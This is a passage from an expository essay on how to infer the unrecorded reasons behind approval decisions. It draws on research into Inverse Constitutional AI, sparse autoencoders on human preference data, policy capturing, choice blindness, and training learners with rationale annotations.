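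The researchers also asked whether the judges could have been using the face as a guide to risk. For that to explain the decisions, the face-based prediction would have to be nearly twice as strongly related to rearrest across all defendants as it was among those released. Nobody can observe whether jailed defendants would have been rearrested, but the relationship among them would have to be almost five times as strong as among those released to make up the difference. The researchers tentatively conclude that the judges were making a mistake. If so, a court that trained a model on these decisions would want to remove this influence.

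### Writing principles that reproduce people's choices

With text, a language model can propose the reasons directly. In constitutional AI, a developer gives a language model a written list of principles, called a constitution, and the model judges answers by it. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse the process. They start with a record in which people compared two answers and chose the better one, and they look for the constitution that would lead a model to make the same choices:

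maximise agreement(p_o, p_M(c)) over constitutions c, with |c| ≤ n

Here p_o stands for the people's original choices and p_M(c) for the choices that language model M makes when it follows constitution c. The limit n on the number of principles keeps the list short enough to read. The search has five steps:

1. A language model looks at each pair of answers, together with the person's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
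2. Software groups principles with similar meanings into clusters.
3. It keeps one principle at random from each cluster.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair and picks the first answer, the second answer or "not relevant".
5. Software discards principles that don't help to reproduce the choices, and those that were relevant to less than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct choices minus incorrect ones and keeps the top n.

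The researchers first tried this on invented choices whose underlying principles they knew. One set of 30 pairs followed three arbitrary preferences, for cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon over raspberry ice cream. A second set favoured truthful, helpful and polite answers, and a third reversed the second set's choices. The software often recovered principles close to the real ones. When the model followed them, it agreed clearly more often with the arbitrary and reversed choices, but the truthful set left little room for improvement.

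They then used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs that four people had each judged. The software derived principles from 65 pairs, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged 65 others. GPT-4o agreed with the human choices about as often with the principles as without them. This is only weak evidence for the principles, because the model would have made most of the same choices anyway.

A harder test reversed all the human choices. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without principles and 66% with them. In a larger test, with 324 pairs for deriving the principles and 324 for testing, it agreed with 34% and 61%. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles, so the score depends on both the principles and the model that applies them. Both models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may follow such instructions more reliably.

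### Could a different list do equally well?

The reversed test suggests that a single instruction to choose the answer the model would normally reject might reproduce more of the choices than a whole constitution, without showing what people valued in the answers. If GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices when it had no principles, then picking the opposite of its usual answer every time would have matched about 73%, and about 66% in the larger test. Both figures are higher than those for the generated principles.

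Findeis and colleagues accept that their constitutions are "non-unique". Chance affects which principle survives from each cluster. Different principles can also fit the same record equally well, as with the magistrates' decision trees, such as "prefer the longer answer" and "prefer the more detailed answer" when longer answers are nearly always more detailed. Written principles may be more misleading than trees, because a well-phrased principle sounds like something a person would have had in mind.

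### Sparse autoencoders on preference data

Another approach finds the patterns first and describes them afterwards. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) applied it to seven datasets of choices between two answers. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from only a few active features. Each dataset's autoencoder had 32 features, about four of which were active for any one pair.

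The features had no names at first. A language model described what distinguished the answers in five pairs for which a feature was strongly active, for example "uses emojis". Another model then applied that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers dropped the feature if the results did not correlate with its activity.

So far, the method has not used the verdicts. The features show what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the ways the two answers differ often enough for people's choices to show what they prefer. If both answers always use headings, for instance, the record can't show whether people like headings. Similarly, the purchasing record had no repeat supplier without a passed check, so it couldn't show how the approver would treat one.

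Only then did the researchers compare each feature with the choices, using this model:

Pr(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

The value z shows how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, and ℓ is the difference in length, which often affects people's choices. The function σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. If β is large and positive, people tended to choose the answer with more of the feature, even after allowing for length. These are some of the results, as changes in an answer's chance of being chosen:

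| Source of the choices | Feature of the answer | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| HH-RLHF, a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
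| Reddit votes | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

The features predicted choices fairly well. On average, their improvement over guessing was 67% of a fine-tuned language model's, though only 30% on HH-RLHF. So even accurate descriptions can leave out much of the information that a less readable model can use.

Movva and colleagues also compared their ten strongest features with ten principles from Inverse Constitutional AI on each of five datasets. In total, 43 of their 50 features and 28 of the 50 principles significantly predicted people's choices. When the researchers put both lists into one model, the numbers fell to 34 and 21, probably because the lists partly described the same preferences. Each list also contained useful information that the other lacked. For instance, none of the principles for Chatbot Arena mentioned the preference for unsafe answers over refusals.

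As with the magistrates, combining people's choices can hide their disagreements. In Community Alignment, people overall strongly preferred lists to paragraphs, but the researchers estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs.

Other researchers have used sparse autoencoders on the internal activity of language models. *SparseRM* (2025) identifies the features in a Google model that best distinguish preferred answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It links four of the top ten features to judging whether a statement is correct. Their labels include "negation or disagreement" and "untrue remarks", but also "joking, kidding, pranks", which is less clearly related to correctness. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), one feature associated with human approval responds to calculations and programming, and another to ethical matters such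 as privacy and respect. Such labels describe what a model represents when it reads an answer, which may differ from people's reasons for preferring it. For example, people who preferred an answer with calculations may have done so because the result was correct.

### When a matching reason is the wrong one

People probably rejected the answers behind the largest effect in the table because sustainability had little to do with their questions, although the effect looks like a dislike of environmentalism. Movva and colleagues read some of the answers because 75% of the people who made these choices described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. One user had asked for help building a website, and the rejected answer began with the environmental impact of web hosting. Another had wanted ideas for a formal outfit and got advice about renting clothes to reduce waste.

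The method could hardly have found this reason on its own, because its features came only from the answers, and an answer's relevance also depends on the question. Sustainability was a proxy, and a learner that relied on it might mark down answers to people who had asked about sustainability. The researchers noticed the problem because the proposed reason was surprising. If the proxy had been something people might well dislike, such as repetition, they might not have looked further.

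The other features had some independent support. In part of Community Alignment, people had written down why they preferred an answer, and the method had not used these explanations. A language model classified about 60% of 5,000 explanations as mentioning at least one of the four active features. About a third mentioned at least one of four inactive features chosen at random, so some of the matches were probably coincidental. The comparison also ignored direction, so praise for an answer's sustainability counted as a match even if the feature predicted rejection. Even a true match shows only that the inferred reason agrees with a stated one.

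Testing a principle on new cases guards against coincidences in the old ones, but it doesn't expose a proxy that still tracks the real reason in the new cases. If the purchasing department ran one of these programs on its requests and the covering emails, the program could easily propose "approve requests from suppliers the firm has used before". That rule would keep scoring well as long as familiar suppliers tended to have passed the check. If some of the emails mentioned a security clearance, the program might propose the real reason as well.

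Searching for the best match also favours reasons that apply often over those that apply rarely. By default, Inverse Constitutional AI discards principles that apply to less than 10% of cases. This filter would remove a purchasing rule against suppliers in sanctioned countries if the rule applied to only three requests in 100, even if it decided all three. A proxy that applies to every request and usually predicts the decision would rank near the top.

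A developer doesn't always need to know whether a feature was the actual reason for people's choices. Movva and colleagues point out that a model will learn any feature that predicts those choices, whatever caused them. They reversed the choices in the 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A model trained on the altered record scored 46.2% on a safety test, up from 8.9%, with no clear loss on other tests. Guessing would have scored 25%. They didn't need to know why users had voted against refusals to make this correction. But telling users what they were thinking, or predicting their choices once refusals are worded differently, requires stronger evidence, such as an experiment on the users themselves.

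### Machine-drafted justifications in the record

Some commercial software now writes proposed reasons into approval records. Immuta, which sells software for controlling access to data, offers a tool for data stewards, the employees who decide who may see a dataset. According to Immuta's *Understanding Review Assist*, the tool looks for trends in past decisions about the dataset and in the requesters' groups and attributes. It then recommends approval, temporary approval or refusal, and gives a risk score that is low when the request fits the trend. It also drafts a justification from those trends and from justifications that people entered earlier, and places it in the response that the steward will submit.

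Immuta gives an example with nine past requests. Stewards refused all four interns and approved the other five people. Clete, who works in sales, then requests access. The tool recommends approval because he isn't an intern, and drafts the justification that a high percentage of users with similar characteristics have had access.

The stewards' reasons suggest a different rule. Four of the five approvals mention what the person would do with the data, such as making payments or working on an engineering project. One person in marketing got access because she was "not using for direct targeting". A salesperson might want the data for direct targeting, but the example doesn't include Clete's purpose. The nine decisions are consistent with both "approve anyone who isn't an intern" and "approve anyone with an acceptable purpose". Immuta has a version in limited release that also uses requesters'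 answers on the form, which could help if the form asks about purpose.

The refusals are ambiguous too. One steward wrote that the firm couldn't share the data with temporary employees, a rule that would also exclude a contractor who wasn't an intern. The groups in the example fit either that rule or one about interns, but the steward's comment shows which one the steward applied.

Stewards can change the decision and edit the justification if they disagree with the recommendation, or leave the draft as it is if they agree. Many will probably leave it unchanged, judging by how readily people approve permission prompts from habit. The record will then contain a fluent justification submitted under the name of someone who may barely have read it. If the steward would have refused without the recommendation, then the recommendation was part of why they approved, but only the trend appears in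 the justification.

Later drafts could make this worse. If stewards write 20 justifications themselves and then submit 80 drafts unchanged, four-fifths of the justifications on file are the software's own text. Immuta says new drafts draw on human-entered justifications, but it doesn't document whether the software distinguishes text a steward typed from a draft a steward submitted unchanged. If the software doesn't, it could base later guesses about the stewards' reasons on its earlier ones. The decisions have a similar problem, because each approval that follows a recommendation strengthens the trend behind the next recommendation.

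An analyst who later used this record to check an inferred reason could be badly misled. The comparison with written explanations in Community Alignment was informative because people had written them and the software had not seen them. If people had accepted explanations drafted from the same patterns, the comparison would only have tested the software's output against itself. To prevent this, an organisation would need to store each draft separately from the final text and record whether the approver edited it and whether they saw the recommendation before deciding. It could also withhold the recommendation on a random sample of requests, so that some verdicts and justifications still came from people alone.

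## Can the approvers be asked afterwards?

Asking the approver is the obvious way to recover an unrecorded reason, but even a sincere answer may be wrong. Psychologists have tested people's explanations of their decisions by comparing them with formulas fitted to those decisions, and by secretly changing something about a decision to see whether the explanations reflect the change.

### Policy capturing

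The first method goes by the name of policy capturing or judgment analysis. Both terms date from the early 1960s and from work connected with Lackland, a US Air Force base, according to the Brunswik Society (2022). An analyst takes many cases that one person has scored and finds the weighted sum of the cases' features that comes closest to the scores:

J = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₖXₖ

J is the predicted score, each X is a feature, and each b is that feature's weight. For yes-or-no verdicts, the analyst can use the sum to predict the probability of approval instead.

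Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, converted these weights into shares that add up to 100%. A feature's share is βr/R², where β is its weight when all features are on the same scale, r is its correlation with the scores, and R² is the proportion of the variation in the scores that the formula explains. Suppose an approver's scores for a set of purchase requests have correlations of 0.6 with low price and 0.3 with lack of urgency, and the two features are uncorrelated with each other. For uncorrelated features β equals r, so R² is 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45, and the shares are 80% and 20%. Hoffman also asked people to divide 100 points among the features according to how much each had mattered. An approver who gave 50 points to each feature in this example would have overestimated how much urgency affected their scores.

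The shares are harder to interpret when features are correlated. An approver may like good-quality equipment and dislike high prices, in a record where better equipment costs more. The two influences can cancel out, so that price has no correlation with the scores and gets a share of zero, even though a lower price alone would have raised the score. In an example with the same structure, Hoffman treated zero as the right answer, because ordinary regression can give a weight to a feature that the judge never saw. An analyst can't tell from the scores alone which interpretation is correct, but can avoid the problem by asking approvers to score invented requests whose features vary independently, though some combinations will look odd.

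### How well do stated weights match?

Two of Hoffman's judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information, then rated them again several days later. For Judge 15, the predictions of a simple formula fitted to the ratings correlated at 0.95 with them, about as high as the judge's own consistency allowed. For Judge 18, the correlation was 0.83. Yet Judge 18's stated weights agreed closely with the fitted ones, while Judge 15's were further off, especially for three of the nine items. So a person's ratings can follow a simple formula almost perfectly even if the person can't state its weights accurately.

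A third judge, a counselling psychologist, rated sociability from eight personality scores. He described a complicated method of looking for overall patterns and considering some scores only in pairs. Hoffman built a formula from this description, and its predictions correlated 0.88 with the ratings. A plain weighted sum did slightly better, at 0.91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, but he admitted that he was generalising from one person. He may also have made mistakes when he translated the psychologist's words into mathematics. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, describes such studies as comparing two recovered models, one inferred statistically and one described by the judge, and a mismatch can come from a mistake in either.

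As with the magistrates' decision trees, a formula can fit someone's judgements well without revealing how they think. Hoffman pointed out that X + Y and √(X² + Y² + 2XY) give the same result for positive numbers, so no set of judgements could show which one a judge calculates. He called fitted formulas "paramorphic", a term from mineralogy, where minerals such as calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures.

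This ambiguity does little harm when recovering operative reasons, because both formulas predict the same change in the score if X changes. A proxy does more harm, and Hoffman guarded against proxies by controlling exactly what information his judges received, which an analyst with an old approval log can't do. In the purchasing department, an approver who truthfully says "I go by the check" will seem to have poor self-insight, because the formula can give weight only to the recorded columns, and the check isn't one of them.

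Most early studies of this kind tested clinical psychologists or stockbrokers. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, discuss a 1971 review of these studies, which found serious discrepancies between stated and fitted weights wherever a study allowed the comparison. They were more struck that almost all the studies also found some agreement. They thought the experts had remembered the rules they were taught, and could have given the same weights before seeing any cases. They proposed comparing each expert's stated weights with those learned in training, or with those the expert attributes to a typical colleague. The stated weights would be evidence of insight into the expert's own judgements only if they were more accurate than these.

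Dividing 100 points is also an unfamiliar task, which may make people's knowledge look worse than it is. In studies of self-insight, including *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (Reilly and Doherty, 1992), people were better at recognising their own fitted weights among several sets than at stating them. A purchasing department could show an approver several formulas, some fitted to colleagues' verdicts, and ask which one is theirs. Someone who knows only the department's manual should try the same task, to show how well a person could do with general knowledge alone. If every formula relies on a proxy, though, the approver can only choose the least bad one.

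### Stockings and job applicants

Weights describe a person's policy across many cases, but Nisbett and Wilson also ran experiments on single decisions. In one, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

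People also named influences that had made no difference. In another experiment, students read an extract from a John Updike novel in which a baby drowns. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moving students found the extract, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

These results have limits. Nisbett and Wilson accept that some passers-by may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. We also can't tell from the stocking experiment which individuals were wrong, since some would have chosen the right-hand pair anyway. The researchers had looked for situations where they expected people to be mistaken, although their own predictions about what would have an effect were mostly wrong too.

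A study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows compared people's accounts with outsiders' guesses. Women read a file on an applicant for a counselling job and rated her in four ways. The researchers varied five facts independently, including her academic record, her looks and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. They could therefore measure each fact's true effect on the ratings and compare it with the effect readers reported. Another group, who had not read the file, guessed how such facts would affect them. The table gives the correlations:

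| Rating | Readers' reports and true effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Readers were accurate about intelligence, but so were the outsiders, whose guesses correlated 0.98 with the true effects. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their decisions with shared theories about what usually influences such decisions, and are right when the theory fits. The correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because each one compares averages for only five facts. Averages can also hide individuals who were right about themselves, and a later reanalysis of the study concluded that readers did have some access to their own reasons.

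If Nisbett and Wilson are even partly right, an approver and an auditor could arrive at the same wrong reason because they share theories about why people make decisions.

### Explaining a choice that someone else's hand has changed

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to test individual explanations. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at once. Counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something, they detected no more than 26%. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness".

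Independent raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between the reasons people gave for swapped and unswapped photographs. Some reasons could only have been about the wrong face, as when someone who had picked the blonde said they liked dark hair. Others fitted only the original choice, as when someone praised a woman's smile although the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. An explanation given after a swap can therefore still partly reflect why the person made the original choice.

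The effect has appeared in other settings. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) describe a repeat with 80 people, who detected 27.5% of the swaps. Hall and colleagues (2010) secretly switched foods and scents that people had just chosen, and participants detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* extends the method to investments and pensions. When people missed a switch, 62% of their answers still reflected their initial preferences, while 20% implied a significant change.

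*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) disputes that people are blind to the swaps. The researchers had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer, and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants reported 56% of the swaps when they happened. After the researchers explained the manipulation, participants tried to pick out the swapped pairs. In total, they reported or later identified 92% of the swaps, with few false alarms. Their pupils also widened more after a swap, whether or not they reported the swap.

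Many had clearly noticed the swaps, since 30 of the 41 mentioned them before the researchers explained them. Picking out a swapped pair afterwards is weaker evidence, because someone who missed the swap at the time could still do it by remembering which picture appeared and which one they preferred. Swaps were also easier to catch than in the original study, because participants saw each swapped picture for five seconds and went through eight swaps instead of three, and only 24% spoke up at the first swap.

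Reluctance to speak may not explain the earlier results. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews with his participants had ruled it out. Vogel, in a thesis at Lund University, found that people still missed false feedback when told to look for it. How often people fail to notice probably depends on the task.

On both accounts, an interviewer should ask what the approver remembers deciding before revealing the logged verdict. Ten of Grassi and colleagues' participants never spoke up during the experiment, and eight of them said afterwards that they had noticed the swaps but still gave reasons for the pictures they were shown. Nine thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. An approver whose name is on a wrongly logged verdict might go along with it in the same way. Even a confident, detailed answer doesn't show that the approver made the logged decision.

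### Better questions

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, tried to improve people's accounts. They repeated the photograph experiment with 30 people. For one swapped choice per person, they handed the photograph back face down and interviewed the participant before letting them look. Over 17 to 45 minutes, the interviewer took the participant back through the decision, asking what they had looked at first and what happened next, but never "why". Participants detected 20 of 25 swaps after an interview and 16 of 48 without one.

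The interviewer knew which photographs had been swapped, although the team reports checking that the questions gave no hints about the faces. The order may also have mattered more than the questions, because participants who had an interview went over their memory of the original face before they saw the wrong one, while the others saw the wrong face immediately. The interviews produced accounts averaging 2,900 words, compared with 208 for ordinary answers, but remembering a choice is different from knowing the reason for it. A participant who recalled looking at a smile may still have been influenced by something else.

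Asking approvers about the steps of a decision is useful because people often know things about those steps that observers don't. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people can know what they paid attention to and what they were trying to do. "Did you open the supplier's security file?" is therefore a better question for an approver than "Why did you approve this?" The computer system may also have logged who opened the file. If the approver never opened it and had no other way of knowing the result of the security check, the check can't have been the reason for the approval. If they did open it, the check may have been the reason.

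Defenders of self-report argue that people report a consideration more accurately if they were conscious of it at the time. Nisbett and Wilson partly agree. They expect accurate reports when the real influence was noticeable and plausible and there were few other plausible explanations. A failed security check that stopped a purchase meets these conditions, but less obvious influences, such as the order in which requests arrived or the contrast with the previous one, do not. Nisbett and Wilson also expect people to overlook the influence of things that didn't happen, so an approver who passed a request because they noticed no problems will tend to cite one of its merits instead.

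### At the time, soon after and months later

An approver who writes down a reason with the verdict hasn't had time to forget the case, but the reason can still be wrong. *Beyond Candor* (1990) distinguishes candid judges, who never give reasons that they know didn't persuade them, from introspective ones, who examine their own minds for self-deception. A purchasing approver can likewise be candid without being introspective. Braman and Pickerill (2017), in *Path Dependence in Studies of Legal Decision Making*, recount how political scientists cited studies from the 1940s to the 1960s in which ideology explained judges' votes better than the doctrinal reasons the judges gave. Doctrine may still have influenced those votes, since a factor that predicts votes well may itself be a proxy.

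A reason written at the time shows what the approver was prepared to rely on, whether or not it actually drove the decision. An organisation can hold later approvers to it, as courts do with precedents, or use it to train a learner. An investigator can also test it as an account written before anyone knew how the purchase would turn out.

An interview within minutes or hours of the approval can fill in what the note left out, such as a phone call to the supplier or a file the approver consulted. But speed alone doesn't make the explanation reliable. Nisbett and Wilson usually questioned people within minutes, often within seconds, and still got wrong answers. An early interview is most useful for finding considerations missing from the note while the approver can still remember them and the organisation can still check them.

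After months, the approver may have forgotten the case and reconstruct it from general beliefs. Nisbett and Wilson predicted that explanations would become more stereotyped with delay, but they didn't measure this. They describe an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell in which people changed their opinions after writing essays against their own views. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion as their old one, while a control group remembered accurately. An approver who has become stricter since the approval may likewise describe their current standard as the one they applied then.

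Late interviews are therefore poor evidence about a particular verdict. An analyst can still use them to learn which checks the department ran, when a policy changed and where the old files are. Former approvers can also suggest considerations that the analyst would not have thought to test.

### Does having to give a reason change the verdict?

Nisbett and Wilson argue that some influences survive only because people don't notice them. Someone who knew that position was affecting their choice of stockings would try to correct for it. If so, requiring approvers to justify each verdict may change the decisions that get recorded. They may notice and discard an influence that would otherwise have decided the case. They could also discard a good reason because it is hard to put into words, such as an experienced buyer's unease about the tone of an email.

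Swiss municipalities granted citizenship more readily after elected councils took over the decision from voters. Councils have to justify refusals, which may explain the increase, but the change also put different people in charge. If a purchasing department required written reasons only for refusals, approving would be easier than refusing. An analyst who later found more approvals might conclude that the approvers had become more trusting, when they were only avoiding paperwork.

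Asking approvers to explain a past approval may affect their later decisions. Grassi and colleagues, reviewing earlier work on choice blindness, note reports that people's later preferences and political attitudes can shift towards choices falsely attributed to them. An approver who has defended a wrongly logged approval may therefore be more willing to approve the next similar request.

A department that starts to require reasons should record the date, so that analysts can fit separate models to the verdicts before and after it. It could also measure how the requirement affects verdicts by requiring reasons on a random half of requests and telling approvers which requests need them before they decide. If approval rates or fitted weights differed between the halves by more than chance would explain, the requirement would be the cause.

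## Do annotated reasons keep a learner off irrelevant features?

A department that collects written reasons can also use them to train a learner. Researchers call a reason attached to a training example a rationale annotation, and have tried several ways to use these annotations to stop models from relying on proxies. How well this works depends on the form of the annotation, how it is used in training, and the model.

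### Four forms of annotation

Annotators can mark the part of a text that supports their verdict. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) asked people to highlight the evidence for each label they gave a document, so that a classifier could learn from fewer labelled documents. For example, an annotator might mark the words "greatest" and "family-oriented" in a favourable film review. The 2020 benchmark ERASER combines seven datasets with marked passages.

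Annotators can also explain a verdict in their own words. Each of the about 549,000 training examples in the e-SNLI dataset has a pair of sentences and a label for whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, the first sentence describes a baby playing with a guitar and the second is "A blonde baby." The label is "neutral", and the annotator's explanation is "Not all babies are blonde."

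That explanation adds a fact found in neither sentence, which marking text can't do. In a purchasing record, marks could identify a reason that is in the record but not yet marked, such as a missing quotation. A reason that isn't in the record would need free text, such as "the supplier passed its security check". Even then, the note would cover only the past request, and a new request would still lack the result of the check.

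For the HelpSteer3 dataset, experts compared pairs of AI answers, chose the better one and wrote down why. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) broke 1,000 of these explanations into checklists of separate points, with an average of 4.4 points each. One point is that an answer meant to advertise a product left out the product's name.

Finally, an annotator can make the smallest change to a case that reverses its verdict. Kaushik and colleagues (2020) collected pairs of film reviews by having people edit each original just enough to reverse its opinion. A purchasing approver could remove only the quotation from an approved request and mark the new version as refused. The difference between the two versions would show the reason without a written explanation, as it did in Bench-Capon's refusals with a single fault.

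### How a reason enters training

*When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) distinguishes methods that use an explanation to constrain the model, methods that train the model to predict the explanation, and methods that supply the explanation as an extra input.

For each marked passage, Zaidan and colleagues made a "contrast example", a copy of the document with that passage masked. They then constrained the classifier to be less sure of the label on the copy than on the original. Suppose an approver marks the words "quotation attached" in a request. If the learner scores the full request at 2.0 and the masked copy at 1.9, it has barely used those words, so training pushes the two scores apart.

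Annotators may not mark every passage that mattered. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, allow for this by modelling how annotators choose which passages to mark. They assume that the annotator knows the right weights for the evidence and picks passages partly at random, and they use the marks to help infer those weights.

Masking makes a learner use the marked evidence but doesn't stop it from using other features as well. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalise those other features directly. Their network minimises

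L = − Σ y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ θ_i²

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong verdicts, where y_nk is 1 if case n received verdict k and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_nk is the probability the model gives to that verdict. The last term keeps the model's weights θ small. In the middle term, A_nd is 1 if an annotator marked feature d as irrelevant in case n, and 0 otherwise. The derivative, or gradient, measures how much the model's output would change if that feature changed slightly. The middle term therefore penalizes the model for being sensitive to features the annotator ruled out, and λ₁ sets the strength of the penalty.

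The effect is easiest to see in a model that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability of approval, p. The squared term for one irrelevant feature is w²(1 − 2p)², where w is the feature's weight. This is close to w² when p is near 0 or 1, so training pushes the weight towards zero.

In the purchasing record with the security-check column added, "passed the check" and "passed the check or is familiar" both matched all 100 verdicts. If an approver says previous use is irrelevant, only the second rule incurs a penalty, so the learner should settle on the approver's own rule.

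If the check column is missing, the same annotation removes the only useful feature. Assuming price, urgency and quotations carry no information here, the learner can do no better than approve everything, which would be right 62 times out of 100 instead of 98. The department could at least tell from this fall in accuracy that the record doesn't contain the reason.

The usual method of trying several values and keeping the one that is most accurate on held-out cases works poorly for λ₁, because those cases contain the same proxy and a model that uses it scores better on them. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the formula are about the same size.

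A simpler method is to train the model to write the explanation along with the verdict. Hase and Bansal reviewed several attempts from 2018 to 2020 and found that none had improved accuracy. They thought it "surprising and possibly concerning" that a model could learn to write coherent explanations without any effect on its verdicts.

Supplying the explanation as an input is also a problem, because a new case doesn't have one yet. Asking a person to write one would defeat the purpose of automation, and an explanation often reveals the verdict. Hase and Bansal therefore let the model look up explanations of similar past cases.

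### Proxies that researchers planted

Ross and colleagues tested their penalty on images of handwritten digits. As an irrelevant feature, they added a small grey square to a random corner of each image. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network was 99.6% accurate on the training images and 55% on the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to about 96%, which the network also reached on images without squares.

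In another experiment, the researchers added four measurements of iris flowers to breast cancer records, matching one species of iris to each diagnosis. A network trained on these records was 92% accurate on average, but 81% accurate when they removed the flower measurements from the test records. A network trained with those measurements marked as irrelevant did about equally well with and without them.

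A third test resembled the purchasing record, because two rules fitted the data perfectly. In one class of small coloured images, the four corners were the same colour and three pixels in the top row were all different colours. In the other class, neither was true. The network always learned the corner rule until the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, and then it learned the top-row rule. The change required about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the data. When the researchers included annotated images in every training batch, 50 were enough. A department might therefore need approvers to annotate only a small share of its old requests.

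These experiments show that the penalty works when someone knows what is irrelevant. An approver may know only what was relevant and mark everything else as irrelevant. If the approver forgets a second reason for the approval, the penalty will suppress that reason too.

Ross and colleagues also suggest a method that needs no annotations. They train a model, mark whatever it relied on most as irrelevant, and train another. Repeating this produces a series of models for an expert to compare, each relying on different features. On the digits, the second model already avoided the squares. This is a way of exploring the Rashomon set, and it has the same limit, because the expert still has to recognise the right model.

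### Can a model tell what an explanation means?

A penalty determines how the reason affects the model, but a model that receives an explanation as an input has to learn how to use it. Hase and Bansal tested this with an invented task, so they would know the correct reason for every label.

Each case was a list of 20 numbers. The first number was a code for a hidden rule, which consisted of two pairs of numbers. For example, 962 stood for the pairs (80, 40) and (17, 27). The second number, 1 or 2, determined which pair to use. If a list began with 962 and 1, its label was positive when it contained more 80s than 40s. The explanation gave the code and both pairs. The 5,000 training cases were split evenly among 500 rules.

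Without explanations, RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, was right about 62% of the time on this task after training on 5,000 cases. Training on ten times as many cases raised this to 87%. With the original 5,000 cases and the ability to look up past explanations, it scored above 98%.

The improvement depended on finding the relevant explanation. When the researchers removed the code from each list, accuracy fell to 54.7%. Likewise, a note that a supplier's certificate has expired can help with a later request only if the learner can tell that the request involves the same supplier.

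Hase and Bansal then tested whether explanations would stop the model from relying on a proxy. In the training data, they made the two pairs always agree, so either could predict the label. They removed this association in the test data. Each explanation now named only the pair that mattered. The model scored about 75%. Giving a positive label whenever either pair favoured one would produce this score, since that rule is always right when the pairs agree and right half the time when they don't.

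Naming the right pair did not help even when the two pairs were unrelated in training. A person would take the two named numbers as an instruction to count them, but the model treated them as two more numbers at the end of a list. The model succeeded only with the original explanations, which gave both pairs, and only when the pairs were unrelated in the training data, so that there was no proxy to avoid.

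Looking up explanations did not improve results on three real datasets, including e-SNLI. Newer language models can follow a written instruction to count two numbers, so they may not fail in this way. They could still take "long-standing supplier" in an approver's note as the reason for the approval when the approver meant it as background.

### Mixed results in 2025

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested marked text on 14 versions of six classification datasets. They used four small language models, which process text with attention weights that determine how much each word contributes. The researchers added a second term to the training objective:

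L = L_task + L_attention

The first term penalises wrong labels, and the second penalises differences between the attention weights in the model's last layer and the annotators' marks. Averaged over three runs, the marks improved performance in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task. Going by the percentages Kamp and colleagues report, only about ten of those improvements were consistent across runs.

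One of the improvements is what we would expect if marks steer a model away from a proxy. When the task is to detect whether a sentence makes an argument, models tend to learn the vocabulary of the training topics instead of the structure of an argument. Training with marks improved BERT's score by 1% on familiar topics and by 14% on new ones, where the old vocabulary was less useful. None of the other three models improved consistently on new topics.

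Kamp and colleagues also tried to predict which marks would help. They used a measure called sufficiency, the difference between the probability a model gives the right label when it sees the whole text and when it sees only the marked words. If the difference is close to zero, the marked words are enough. They expected such marks to be the most useful in training, but found no reliable link between sufficiency and usefulness.

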